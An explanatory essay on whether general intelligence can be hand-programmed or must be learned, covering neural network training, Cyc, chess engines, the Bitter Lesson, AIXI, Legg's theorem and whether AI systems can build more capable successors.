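# Can general intelligence be programmed or must it be learned, and can an AI build a smarter successor?

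## What is code in an AI system, and what is learned?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a computer system with the breadth of a human mind, not just skill at one job. Researchers have tried to build it in two ways. One is to write knowledge and rules of reasoning into a program, as the Cyc project set out to do by hand in 1984. The other is to write a much smaller program that learns from examples, which is how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their systems today. Whether the first way could ever succeed is an old question. A newer one is whether an AI system could design, code or train a more capable successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, a process in which each improvement increases the ability to make the next one.

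General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Sapience is the capacity to reason, understand and act for reasons, and sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain. A being could plausibly have one without the other. A mouse, for example, very likely feels pain but has little ability to reason.

General intelligence is the easiest of these to measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It backs this rough threshold with a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over every task a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can run that many tasks, so researchers rely on finite tests. Most of the evidence on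 both questions is of this kind, such as exam scores, working speed and the share of a job that a machine finishes unaided. It shows what systems can do, but bears only indirectly on whether they understand anything and hardly at all on whether they feel.

### How a network learns to predict a word

Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units, loosely modeled on brain cells, with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total.

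Suppose a very small network is trained only to guess the next word of a sentence. It receives "the child drank the", and the next word in the training text is "milk". The words go in as numbers, which pass through the layers to produce a score for every word in a small vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Early in training, the weights are still close to their random starting values, so the guess is bad, say 10% for "milk" and 30% for "car".

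Training is the automatic adjustment of weights so that the network does better. Suppose that one unit, just before the final scores, gives a signal of 0.5 for this sentence, and that its connection to "milk" has a weight of 0.20 and its connection to "car" a weight of 0.40. For these last connections the usual rule is:

change in weight = step size × (target − probability) × signal

The target is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. With a step size of 0.1, the weight toward "milk" goes up by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.045, to 0.245. The weight toward "car" goes down by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, to 0.385. If the same sentence appears again and only this unit's connections have changed, the probability of "milk" is slightly more than 10.2%.

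That step is tiny, and training consists of an enormous number of them. For weights deeper inside the network, the program works backward from the error, using the chain rule of calculus to find which way to move each weight and how far. This procedure is called gradient descent. A programmer writes the update formula and the layout of the network, but the network learns that children drink milk from the text, not from a rule someone wrote.

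The weights stay fixed once training stops. Running the finished network to get output is called inference. The network produces probabilities for the next word, an ordinary program picks a word and adds it to the sentence, and the cycle repeats. Training and inference both use compute, which can mean the amount of calculation or the chips that do it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then use other kinds of training. In one, the network generates answers to math or programming problems, an automatic check marks them, and the weights shift toward whatever produced the correct ones. People write the check, but the weights still come from the adjustment procedure.

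### The size of the code and the size of the weights

The code for all this can be very short. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a program that fits the entire method into 200 lines of Python. Those lines cover the data, the network, the weight updates and the loop that generates new text. The program works on letters instead of words. According to *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a course handout on the program, the network has 4,192 weights and learned from 32,033 first names. Given a letter, it makes up a name. Karpathy writes that everything beyond those 200 lines "is just efficiency". That seems right as a description of the algorithm, though without that efficiency a network hundreds of millions of times larger would be unaffordable.

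*nanochat*, an open-source repository released by Karpathy (2025), is closer to a usable product. It takes a language model through every stage, from raw text to a chat window. One file defines the network, another updates the weights, and others feed in text, score the results and run the trained model. In a blog note on the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) put its length at around 8,000 lines. By March 2026 the code could train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about two hours on eight rented chips, for about $48. Training GPT-2 itself took 168 hours and cost about $43,000.

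GPT-2 has about 1.6 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 3 gigabytes, while Karpathy's 8,000 lines of code take up about a third of a megabyte. The Chinese company Moonshot has released a much larger open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files take up 1.56 terabytes, which is about four and a half bits per weight. Moonshot's training code is surely much longer than Karpathy's, but even if it were a thousand times longer, the weights would still take up several thousand times as much space as the code.

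Those trillions of numbers, which nobody typed, come from the training data as well as the code, and the data can matter as much as the code. In March 2026 a contributor to *nanochat* cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a different collection of text.

File size is also a poor guide to how much information a file contains. A better measure is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string or object. A string of a million zeros has a tiny complexity because a one-line program can print it. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results as zeros and ones, the shortest program that prints the record almost certainly has to contain nearly all of it. This is because there are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,990 programs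 shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one record in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the string. However, no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, because finding a short program does not rule out a shorter one. The weights of a trained network presumably lie between the zeros and the coin tosses, and where they lie matters for how short a program for general intelligence could be.

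### Four meanings of "coding a successor"

An AI system consists of code, data and weights, so "an AI codes its successor" can mean at least four things, and whether it can happen depends on which one is meant. AI systems already rewrite the programs around a model and contribute code and data to training. Attempts to have a model write weights directly have so far produced modest edits to existing networks. An AI that runs all of AI research by itself is still a goal.

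**Editing the scaffold.** A scaffold is the ordinary program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop to work in. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lists typical parts, including standing instructions, code that passes the model's requests to tools, and code that picks the final answer out of the model's output. With a suitable scaffold, a model becomes a coding agent, which writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. Because the scaffold is itself code, the agent can rewrite it. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. It edits its own code and keeps the versions that do best on hidden tests. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so the system improves only by making better use of a fixed model.

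**Editing the code and data that train the next model.** An AI can also write the training program, choose its settings or produce the examples. Gradient descent still sets the weights, so the successor is a learned system even if no human wrote any of the code. Sometimes the code doesn't need to change at all. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by training on games it played against itself, while its design stayed fixed.

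Hebbar and colleagues tried both scaffold edits and training on the task of picking the correct criminal charge, out of 191, from a summary of a Chinese case. One model revised another model's scaffold until progress stalled, raising accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%. It then chose a training method and trained the other model's weights, which raised accuracy to 70.1%. The 20-point gain is not a clean measure of what training adds.

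Much of the scaffold's gain came from a conventional statistical classifier that the editing model built into it, and that classifier also learns from examples. The trained model's reward came from running its programs on the test cases themselves, so 70.1% probably overstates how well the system would do on new cases.

**Writing the weights or the program directly.** The AI could write the successor itself, without training it, either as a program of explicit rules like Cyc or as the numbers inside a network. This is the only one of the four meanings in which the successor would be programmed rather than learned. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a limited form of this on a model with 27 billion weights. The model examined its own right and wrong answers to math problems and wrote short programs that altered its weights, with no access to gradient descent. An edit was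 kept only if it raised the score on 500 hidden problems, and the edited model then wrote the next edit.

After five rounds, accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems had risen from 76.30% to 77.75%. With four attempts at each problem, that is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, a gain small enough that luck may explain part of it. The fifth round produced no improvement. The model also started with weights from ordinary training, so the experiment provides little evidence about writing a network from scratch.

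**Running the whole research process.** In the most ambitious version, the AI decides what to investigate, designs and runs the experiments, interprets them and trains the next model, using any of the other methods along the way. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers on self-improvement by what the system improves, and only 139 dealt with AI that does research. They argue that every kind of self-improvement depends on its evaluator, the test or measure that decides whether a change is an improvement. Research is harder to evaluate than a scaffold edit, which can be scored on a fixed test, because part of the work is deciding what is worth testing. People still audited the results in nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed.

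The companies themselves also treat this last version as unfinished. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, gives a timeline of the company's history. Chatbots supplied snippets of code from 2023, coding agents edited whole files from 2025, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. The timeline gives the date "20XX?" for the stage at which agents build and train models themselves.

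## Can people write general intelligence by hand?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how long the job would take. Turing (1950) had proposed an "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that a program able to play it well would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that pace for fifty years would write:

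60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

That is enough if they all work every day and, as Turing added, throw nothing away. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, or half the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by Turing's figures.

Turing wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experiences, so a programmer could write a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make the program short. He didn't expect anyone to get it right the first time, so the experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, except that an experimenter who can see why a version fails doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation.

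Turing left open how much to build into the child program. It could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference and a store of definitions and facts. He doubted that rewards and punishments alone could teach it much, because each one conveys so little information, so he also wanted to give it instructions in a symbolic language. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, which is roughly the position of people who train neural networks today.

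Writing the adult mind directly would take 3,000 person-years by Turing's figures. The Cyc project has spent about 2,000.

### The knowledge nobody writes down

The most successful hand-written AI programs of the 1980s were expert systems. An expert system consists of if-then rules, which programmers obtain by interviewing specialists, and an inference engine, which chains the rules together to reach conclusions. One saved the computer maker DEC about $40 million a year. But these programs could make serious mistakes outside their specialty. For example, if a user reported reddish spots on a rusty car, a medical program might diagnose measles because its rules didn't include the fact that cars can't get the disease.

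The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down the everyday knowledge that experts such as doctors don't think to mention. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) argues that a program can't get this knowledge by reading, because it needs the knowledge to understand what it reads. For example, a reader uses such knowledge to tell that "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and that it would mean the demonstrators if the verb were "advocated".

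Lenat planned to "prime the pump" by having his team write about a million rules by hand. These would cover a good part of common sense, so that from the mid-1990s the program would know enough to learn the rest from text. Most of the rules are things too obvious to print, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat wrote that he had known the chance of success was small, and that he saw no alternative.

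### Writing a rule and using it

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) is an account of Cyc that Lenat wrote shortly before his death in 2023 with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. It explains how the staff found their rules. They read random passages and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the head is the horse's. If the sentence said "roof" instead of "head", the roof would be the barn's. The rules behind these readings are that horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns don't have heads.

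A staff member would then generalize as far as seemed safe, in this case to "animals have heads", and add related facts. A horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. Finally the staff member would translate all this into a logical language. A rule about parents looks like this:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". In English, if x is a person and the parent of y, then x loves y.

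Lenat and Marcus use this rule to answer a question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program also needs five other rules:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
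- People smile when something makes them happy.

The inference engine starts by assuming the opposite, that the person is not smiling. It combines the rules about daughters and love to conclude that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. According to the description of the scene, she had never walked before, so the person has just seen someone they love accomplish something significant. That makes the person happy, and happy people smile. This contradicts the starting assumption, so the program rejects it and answers yes. Anyone who wants to know why can read the chain of steps.

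The logic is valid, but the rules are only usually true. If each of the six held 95% of the time, independently, all six would hold at once only about 74% of the time. Cyc mostly avoids such numbers. Lenat had seen builders of expert systems give rules certainties like 0.99982 and then adjust the last decimal places to make one rule beat another. That becomes unmanageable with dozens of people and hundreds of thousands of rules. In Cyc, each rule is true by default. The program collects arguments for and against an answer, and further rules determine which arguments to prefer. A more specific rule usually beats a more general one, so a rule about gym teachers overrides the rule that teachers spend most of the day sitting down.

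A well-chosen rule can save a lot of work. Separating the 10,000 most common kinds of living things pair by pair would take on the order of a hundred million rules like "no moose is a mouse". Cyc's staff instead loaded the standard biological classification and added a single rule saying that nothing belongs to two groups unless one group is part of the other.

Making Cyc fast was harder, because a logic that can express nearly anything people say is very slow to reason in. Cyc had a general-purpose reasoner as a last resort, but more than a million queries in a row reached it and ran out of time, so the team quietly switched it off around 2013. Cyc relied instead on about 1,100 specialized reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can find that Austin is in the Milky Way with a single lookup. Another only balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task,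 the staff would often ask human experts how they did it quickly, then write another reasoner. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that people were writing Cyc's ways of thinking by hand as well as its facts.

### What forty years of work produced

By 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written rules, after 100 person-years of work. Knees (2026), in the newsletter column *Linas Labor*, estimates that it had 25 million by 2023, while Liu, in *Cyc*, an unfriendly history of the project, gives a final size of 30 million. The cost is even less certain. Liu estimates a total of $200 million, with $60 million spent by 2002, but Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, puts the first decade alone at $100 million.

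Some of this was useful. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. A doctor could type a request for patients who had an infection after a certain heart procedure, and the system was meant to find them and show the reasoning behind its answer. Lenat said that the project needed about 120,000 new rules, but that 95% of the rules used to answer the queries were already in Cyc. If he was right, this is decent evidence that general knowledge is useful in a specialized field.

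Lenat and Marcus report that another project with the clinic started from statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Most of the links were noise. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it, for example from a mutation through a protein to early bone loss. Such a chain often implied something else about the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

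Experts disagree about what Cyc achieved. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who called Cyc the first demonstration that explicit rules can capture a significant part of common sense. Liu concludes that Cyc's commercial uses were ordinary database and expert-system work, of the kind IBM and Oracle also sell, and finds no sign that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage.

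Cyc failed to start learning on its own. The estimated number of rules it needed rose from a million in the original plan to 10 million in 1991 and 100 million in 2001. In 2016 Lenat described the general knowledge base as essentially done, but Cyc still couldn't learn by reading. The obstacle was translating English into logic. In a 2006 test by Cycorp, human reviewers judged only about half of the translated sentences correct.

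Lenat and Marcus hoped language models would do the translating. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked impressive at first, but they then noticed that it represented the date as touching the object.

Liu suspects that even a perfect translator wouldn't have been enough, because much of what a sentence conveys has no equivalent in formal logic. That seems plausible given the history of machine translation, where other companies also tried using a universal language of concepts and lost to statistical methods. But Cycorp published little, never released the full system and didn't enter it in public tests, so it is hard to know how much common sense Cyc had, or how it would have compared with a learned system given the same funding.

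### Hand-written and learned judgment in chess

Chess allows a much better comparison, because programs can play each other thousands of times. A conventional chess program has two main parts. The search lists the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth. The evaluation scores the position at the end of each line of moves. The program then works backward from these scores to choose a move, assuming that each side plays its best move. Alpha-beta search skips lines that can't change the result.

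For decades people wrote the evaluation by hand, starting with simple values such as one point for a pawn and three for a knight. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an evaluation with about 8,000 features and could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Adding a feature was sometimes hard. The hardware of an earlier machine in the same line, Deep Thought 2, couldn't recognize when each side had one bishop and the bishops were on opposite-colored squares, which makes a draw much more likely. The engineers added a software patch for this and similar gaps. The patch slowed the machine and caused odd errors in the search, but they kept it because the knowledge it added mattered more.

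AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no hand-written chess knowledge beyond the rules. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, it beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. But AlphaZero also used different hardware and a different kind of search, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of learning to evaluate positions.

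Stockfish's own developers ran the cleaner experiment two years later. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports what happened when they kept the alpha-beta search and replaced only the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. The network runs on an ordinary processor, because a typical move changes only part of its calculation. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. If a draw counts as half a point, it scored 63.04%. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength, that is a lead of:

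400 × log10(0.6304 / 0.3696) ≈ 93 points

In somewhat longer games on eight processor threads, the lead was about 89 points.

The two approaches overlapped. The developers had already tuned the hand-written evaluation by having versions of the program play each other, which is a kind of learning. The network learned from scores that a chess engine had given to millions of positions, so it probably picked up some hand-written knowledge. Stockfish was far stronger than any human long before it had a network, which shows that people can write superhuman judgment by hand, at least for a board game, although learned judgment turned out to be better.

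Stockfish has kept getting better and regularly wins the main engine championships. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written evaluation completely in 2024. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, with scores from a larger network built by Leela, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method. The search is still ordinary code, which in Stockfish 18 could examine more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. People also still choose the network's inputs, such as which pieces are under threat.

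So chess programs came to learn how to judge positions, while people still wrote the rules and the look-ahead search by hand. That division works because the rules of chess are exact and fit on a few pages, but nobody has rules like that for everyday life.

### Why hand-written knowledge stalls

People know a lot that they can't put into words, so interviewing experts captures only the part they can explain. A strong chess player can see that a position is bad without being able to give a formula for it. Lenat and Marcus admit that it may be impossible to express, even in English, what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and a logical language has the same limitation.

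The rules people can explain have exceptions, which people tend to notice only when something goes wrong. Cyc's rules once implied that a bronze statue was still a statue after it had melted. Someone had correctly written that bronze is still bronze when it melts, but no one had added that a statue needs to keep its shape.

Any two rules could also conflict, and thirty million rules form about 4.5 × 10^14 pairs. Cyc limited the problem by dividing its knowledge into contexts, about 10,000 of which had names, so that a rule about Star Wars could not interfere with one about real life. But someone then had to put each rule in the right context, and outside researchers found that this could take a trained person several minutes. Hiring more people did not solve this, because total output generally fell when Cycorp tried larger teams.

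*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is sympathetic to explicit rules, but it concedes that nobody could write down by hand everything a language model learns in training fast enough to keep it current as the world changes.

Neural networks get exceptions wrong too. To correct these mistakes, developers can add examples and run the same training procedure, which adjusts all the weights together, so nobody has to work out which rules conflict. But there is usually no single line of code behind a mistake that developers can find and fix.

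### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), turned this history into a general argument in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton describes how, over seventy years of AI, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but then progress leveled off, and a more general method that could use more compute overtook their programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

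His explanation is that compute keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a research project, the available compute is roughly fixed, so building in knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a longer period, compute grows enormously, and search and learning are the two methods that can keep making use of it. He recommended that researchers build in methods for discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

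Cyc and Stockfish both fit this argument well, and Stockfish switched a year after the essay came out. But the argument is based on a handful of famous cases. It is also about where a field ends up in the long run, so a team with one computer and a deadline may still be right to write some rules.

Sutton disagrees with the many people who regard large language models as the lesson's greatest success. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models imitate what people have written and have no goal in the world against which their output could be judged wrong. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On this view, training on a huge collection of human text is one more way of building in human knowledge. The criticism is reasonable for a model trained only to predict text, but it applies less well to current systems, which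 developers also train on problems where an automatic check rewards the right answer.

Marcus, by contrast, thinks language models have too little explicit structure, and he supports neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with rules and logic. Lenat and Marcus proposed several ways to combine Cyc with a language model. The model could generate candidate rules for Cyc, and Cyc could check the model's output or generate millions of obvious truths to train it on. They argued that text alone leaves gaps because people don't bother to write down obvious things, such as that people believe cats can breathe. In their tests, ChatGPT correctly answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but then answered that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

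Pieter den Hamer, of the research firm Gartner, went further, telling Fortune (2024) that the language-model approach would sooner or later reach a dead end. That prediction looks wrong so far. Models now easily answer questions like the one about Romeo without a store of hand-written common sense.

The neurosymbolic camp has a better case for combining learned models with exact programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, uses a network to suggest steps in a mathematical proof, a coded search to explore them, and the proof checker Lean to reject any step that doesn't follow. With a companion program for geometry, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Coding agents also depend on ordinary programs, which run their code and report the errors. But exact programs are not always necessary. In July 2025, models from OpenAI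 and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the same competition with proofs in plain English and no proof checker.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Sutton counts search among the methods that work, so a learned evaluation inside a coded search is consistent with his view. No one in this dispute thinks a machine can do without knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world built in, and asked how best to encode it.

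People still disagree about whether that knowledge has to be written down by hand. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) argues that some of it should still be explicit. It reports that language models do very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world, but that their knowledge is mostly implicit and practical applications suffer from the lack of a large common-sense database. This is a good reason to want such a database for checking and explaining answers, but a weaker reason to think general intelligence requires one. The hand-written parts of today's strongest systems are mostly search procedures, tools and rules of proof, and contain very little common-sense knowledge.

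### What AI programmers change

Coding agents can write rules much faster than people can. Cyc's staff once estimated that finding, writing and testing a single rule took about 80 minutes. A language model that produces 400 one-byte characters of code a second would write Turing's 125 megabytes in less than four days, and a company could run thousands of copies at once.

This helps with some of the problems that stall hand-coding. A model can update rules as the world changes, and it can state a lot of everyday knowledge that a person would need hours of introspection to put into words. Some researchers now propose using language models to fill the knowledge bases that people never managed to finish. But a million new rules are only useful if they are correct and work together, which is still hard to check. The results would also be an odd example of programmed intelligence, because the rules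 would be knowledge the model learned from text, written out as code.

So far, AI models that write code have mostly written narrow programs, where a test can show whether the code works. Even for these programs, they don't always choose to write rules. In Hebbar and colleagues' criminal-charge experiment, the editing model built in a classifier that learns from examples.

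## How short could the starting program be?

Turing hoped that a child's mind would turn out to be a short program, and Karpathy's 200-line *microgpt* shows how short a learning program can be. With unlimited computing time, a program for fully general intelligence could be extremely short, but no computer could run it. When time is limited, a short program needs something else to make up for its missing length.

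### AIXI, a general agent in one formula

The best-known example is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It interacts with an unknown environment in cycles, each time taking an action and then receiving an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. The environment could be a maze, a chess opponent or an office job. Hutter assumes only that some computer program could simulate it.

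AIXI gives every possible plan p a score:

score(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q), summed over programs q

It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest score. The parts of the formula are:

- q is a program that might be the environment. The sum covers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards the agent has received so far, given its past actions.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so short programs count for much more than long ones.
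- V(p, q) is the total reward that plan p would collect from now on if q were the real environment.

A plan is a complete rule for responding to whatever happens, not a fixed list of actions.

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's history, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits. The shorter program gets eight times as much weight. Plan A would collect a reward of 5 in the 10-bit world and nothing in the 13-bit world, so its relative score is 8 × 5 + 0 = 40. Plan B would collect 4 in the 10-bit world and 20 in the 13-bit world, so it scores 8 × 4 + 20 = 52, and AIXI follows plan B. If the next observation contradicts the 13-bit program, that program drops out of the sum. Plan A is then better, assuming the remaining rewards are the same.

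AIXI learns by ruling out programs, with no separate learning step. It starts with no knowledge of its world except a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor.

As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher Legg-Hutter score, which is a weighted average over all computable tasks. This follows almost directly from AIXI's formula, which defines the agent as maximizing that average. But no agent, including AIXI, can do best in every environment. In Hutter's example, an agent's first action sends it to heaven or hell forever. The left door leads to heaven in one possible world, and the right door does in another. The agent can't find out in advance which world it is in, so whatever it does, it fails completely in one of them.

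Hutter has a stronger guarantee for pure prediction, where a guess doesn't affect what happens next. If a program of K bits generates a sequence, a predictor that weights programs the way AIXI does will make at most about 1.4 × K mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever. For a 1,000-bit program, that is fewer than 1,400 mistakes. How much outside correction the predictor needs therefore depends on how complex its world is.

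Learning from rewards can be far slower than learning to predict. If the only reward is for entering the correct 20-bit password, any agent may need about a million attempts, because each failure rules out only one password. A predictor would make at most about 28 mistakes on a sequence generated by a 20-bit program. This supports Turing's doubt that rewards and punishments alone could teach a machine much.

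*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, here the preference for short programs, as the basis for weighting them. Another problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a bizarre world has a one-line program, and AIXI would start out assigning nearly all its probability to that world. The choice of language therefore builds in knowledge that doesn't appear in the formula.

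### Why nobody can run it

To calculate the sum, AIXI has to identify which programs fit its history. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation. If a program has run for a billion steps with no output, it may be stuck or it may be about to finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can always determine which. AIXI is therefore incomputable, although a computer could get ever closer to the right sum given more time.

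Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it generates every string up to some maximum length and checks whether the string is a valid proof that a particular program never overestimates its future reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are short enough.
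2. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of future reward.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate, receives the next observation and repeats from step 2.

Without the proofs, a bad program could win by producing inflated estimates. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof, so the comparison excludes good programs that lack one.

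AIXItl's code hardly grows as the limits rise, because it only has to contain the limits as numbers, but its running time per cycle grows in proportion to t × 2^l. With l set to 300 bits, or about 38 characters of code, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible programs, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Checking the proofs takes even longer, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

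Hutter believes he reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". That is an achievement, because it was not obvious that general intelligence had a short definition. But those questions contain nearly all of the practical difficulty. AIXI is short because it replaces knowledge with calculation, and it requires more calculation than any computer could do.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the current practice of training large networks to predict internet text can be viewed as an approximation of the same ideal that takes much less computation, since good prediction requires finding compact patterns in the data. They see this as some reason to think that present methods could achieve a great deal, but they call the argument incomplete.

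### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who studied under Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no program that a computer can run is both short and universal. He considered predictors with unlimited time, memory and data that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

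Write K for Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem is that if a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n bits, then:

K(predictor) > n − c

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the predictor, so the predictor has to be about as complex as the most complex sequences on the list.

The proof constructs, for any predictor, an endless sequence that it always guesses wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after reading all the earlier ones. For example, if the predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards repeats the last symbol it read, the sequence is 101010….

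A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(predictor) plus a small constant c. The predictor learns every sequence with complexity up to n, but it never learns this one, so this sequence's complexity must be more than n. K(predictor) + c must therefore also be more than n.

Letting the predictor make random choices doesn't help much. The program can output whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor will do no better than chance. The argument doesn't apply to the incomputable ideal, but only because no program can run it and flip its guesses.

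Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. Most of those bits store the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. A predictor that knows this number can run all the programs side by side and wait until that many have produced enough symbols. Eventually these are exactly the programs that never stop producing output, and the predictor can ignore the rest.

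The theorem limits short starting programs less than it seems to, because a short program can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a record of a million coin tosses, repeated forever, almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, but a simple program that looks for repetition will learn it. The program gets the million bits from the data, so they don't have to be written into it.

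Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n symbols take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all large enough n. In practice, no machine can compute very far into a sequence that takes longer than that. So a short predictor with unlimited time can learn any sequence that a real machine is likely to produce.

But that predictor runs every program up to a certain length, so it is as impractical as AIXItl. The flipping argument still applies to predictors with limited time, so every fast predictor fails completely on some sequence that is almost as fast to compute. A practical learner therefore has sequences it can't predict, and making it less specialized in one respect can't remove all of them. This only rules out learning everything, though, which people can't do either.

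Legg also concluded that above some value of n, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, no one can prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to complexity n, even though such programs exist. If there were a proof, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because predictors this general have no short description. He argued that developing very general predictors must therefore eventually become mainly experimental. AI research has become mainly experimental, but probably because large networks are hard to analyze.

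### What fits in a genome

The human genome provides a biological example of a starting program. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so each takes two bits. That makes:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 / 8 ≈ 775 million bytes

The human genome takes up about 775 megabytes, roughly six times Turing's estimate for a program that could play the imitation game. This probably overstates the information needed to build a brain, since much of the genome may have no function and the rest is also used to build livers and bones. But the figure leaves out the living cell that a child also inherits and that DNA needs to have any effect, much as a program's length leaves out the computer that runs it.

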